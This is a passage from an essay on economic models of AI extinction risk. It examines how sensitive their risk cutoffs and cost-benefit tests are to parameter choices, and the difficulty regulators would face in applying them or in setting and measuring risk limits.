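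Pindyck's distinction between teaching and policy also exempts most of this work from his critique. Jones presents *The A.I. Dilemma* as a way of thinking about the problem and warns against taking the results as prescriptions, and Epoch offers GATE mainly for exploring scenarios. But the papers on safety spending make policy recommendations, so Pindyck's standard for policy models applies to them. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on safety is justified in most of the cases he considers, and Growiec and Prettner write that the world spends far too little.

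No government or AI company appears to have set policy with a growth-versus-extinction model. If a regulator did, the choice of γ would affect real decisions. Suppose a licensing agency approved an AI system only if its risk of causing extinction was below the cutoff in Jones's second model. With 10 percent growth and unchanged mortality, a developer could argue for a γ of 1.01, which gives a cutoff of 35 percent, while an opponent could argue for a γ of 3, which gives a cutoff of 1.9 percent, and both could cite economists. Each would also hire experts to estimate the risk itself, for which no standard method exists.

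An ordinary cost-benefit test would have the opposite problem, because almost any rule would pass. If American lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion in total, as in the earlier calculation, a safety rule costing $100 billion passes if it lowers the chance of extinction by 3 in 100,000. For an official who accepts the latest AI Impacts median of 10 percent, the rule would have to remove only one part in 3,400 of the risk. At the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, it would have to remove one part in 130. Nobody can measure effects that small, so the agency could approve a useless rule as easily as a good one. It could also reject every rule if the official assumed the risk was zero.

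A court would also find it harder to say that zero is wrong for AI extinction than for climate damage. In 2008, judges could point to a range of published estimates of climate damage, and economists had at least some evidence about harvests, storms and rising seas. For AI extinction, a court would have surveys and arguments, and critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor deny that these justify any number.

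A regulator could instead set a limit first, as Britain did for its emissions, and then look for the cheapest way to meet it. This avoids putting a price on extinction. In Gan's model, for example, the monthly chance of losing control of AI has to stay below about 1 percent. But Britain can count its emissions every year to see whether it is on course, while a regulator would have no way to measure whether the risk from AI was below the limit.
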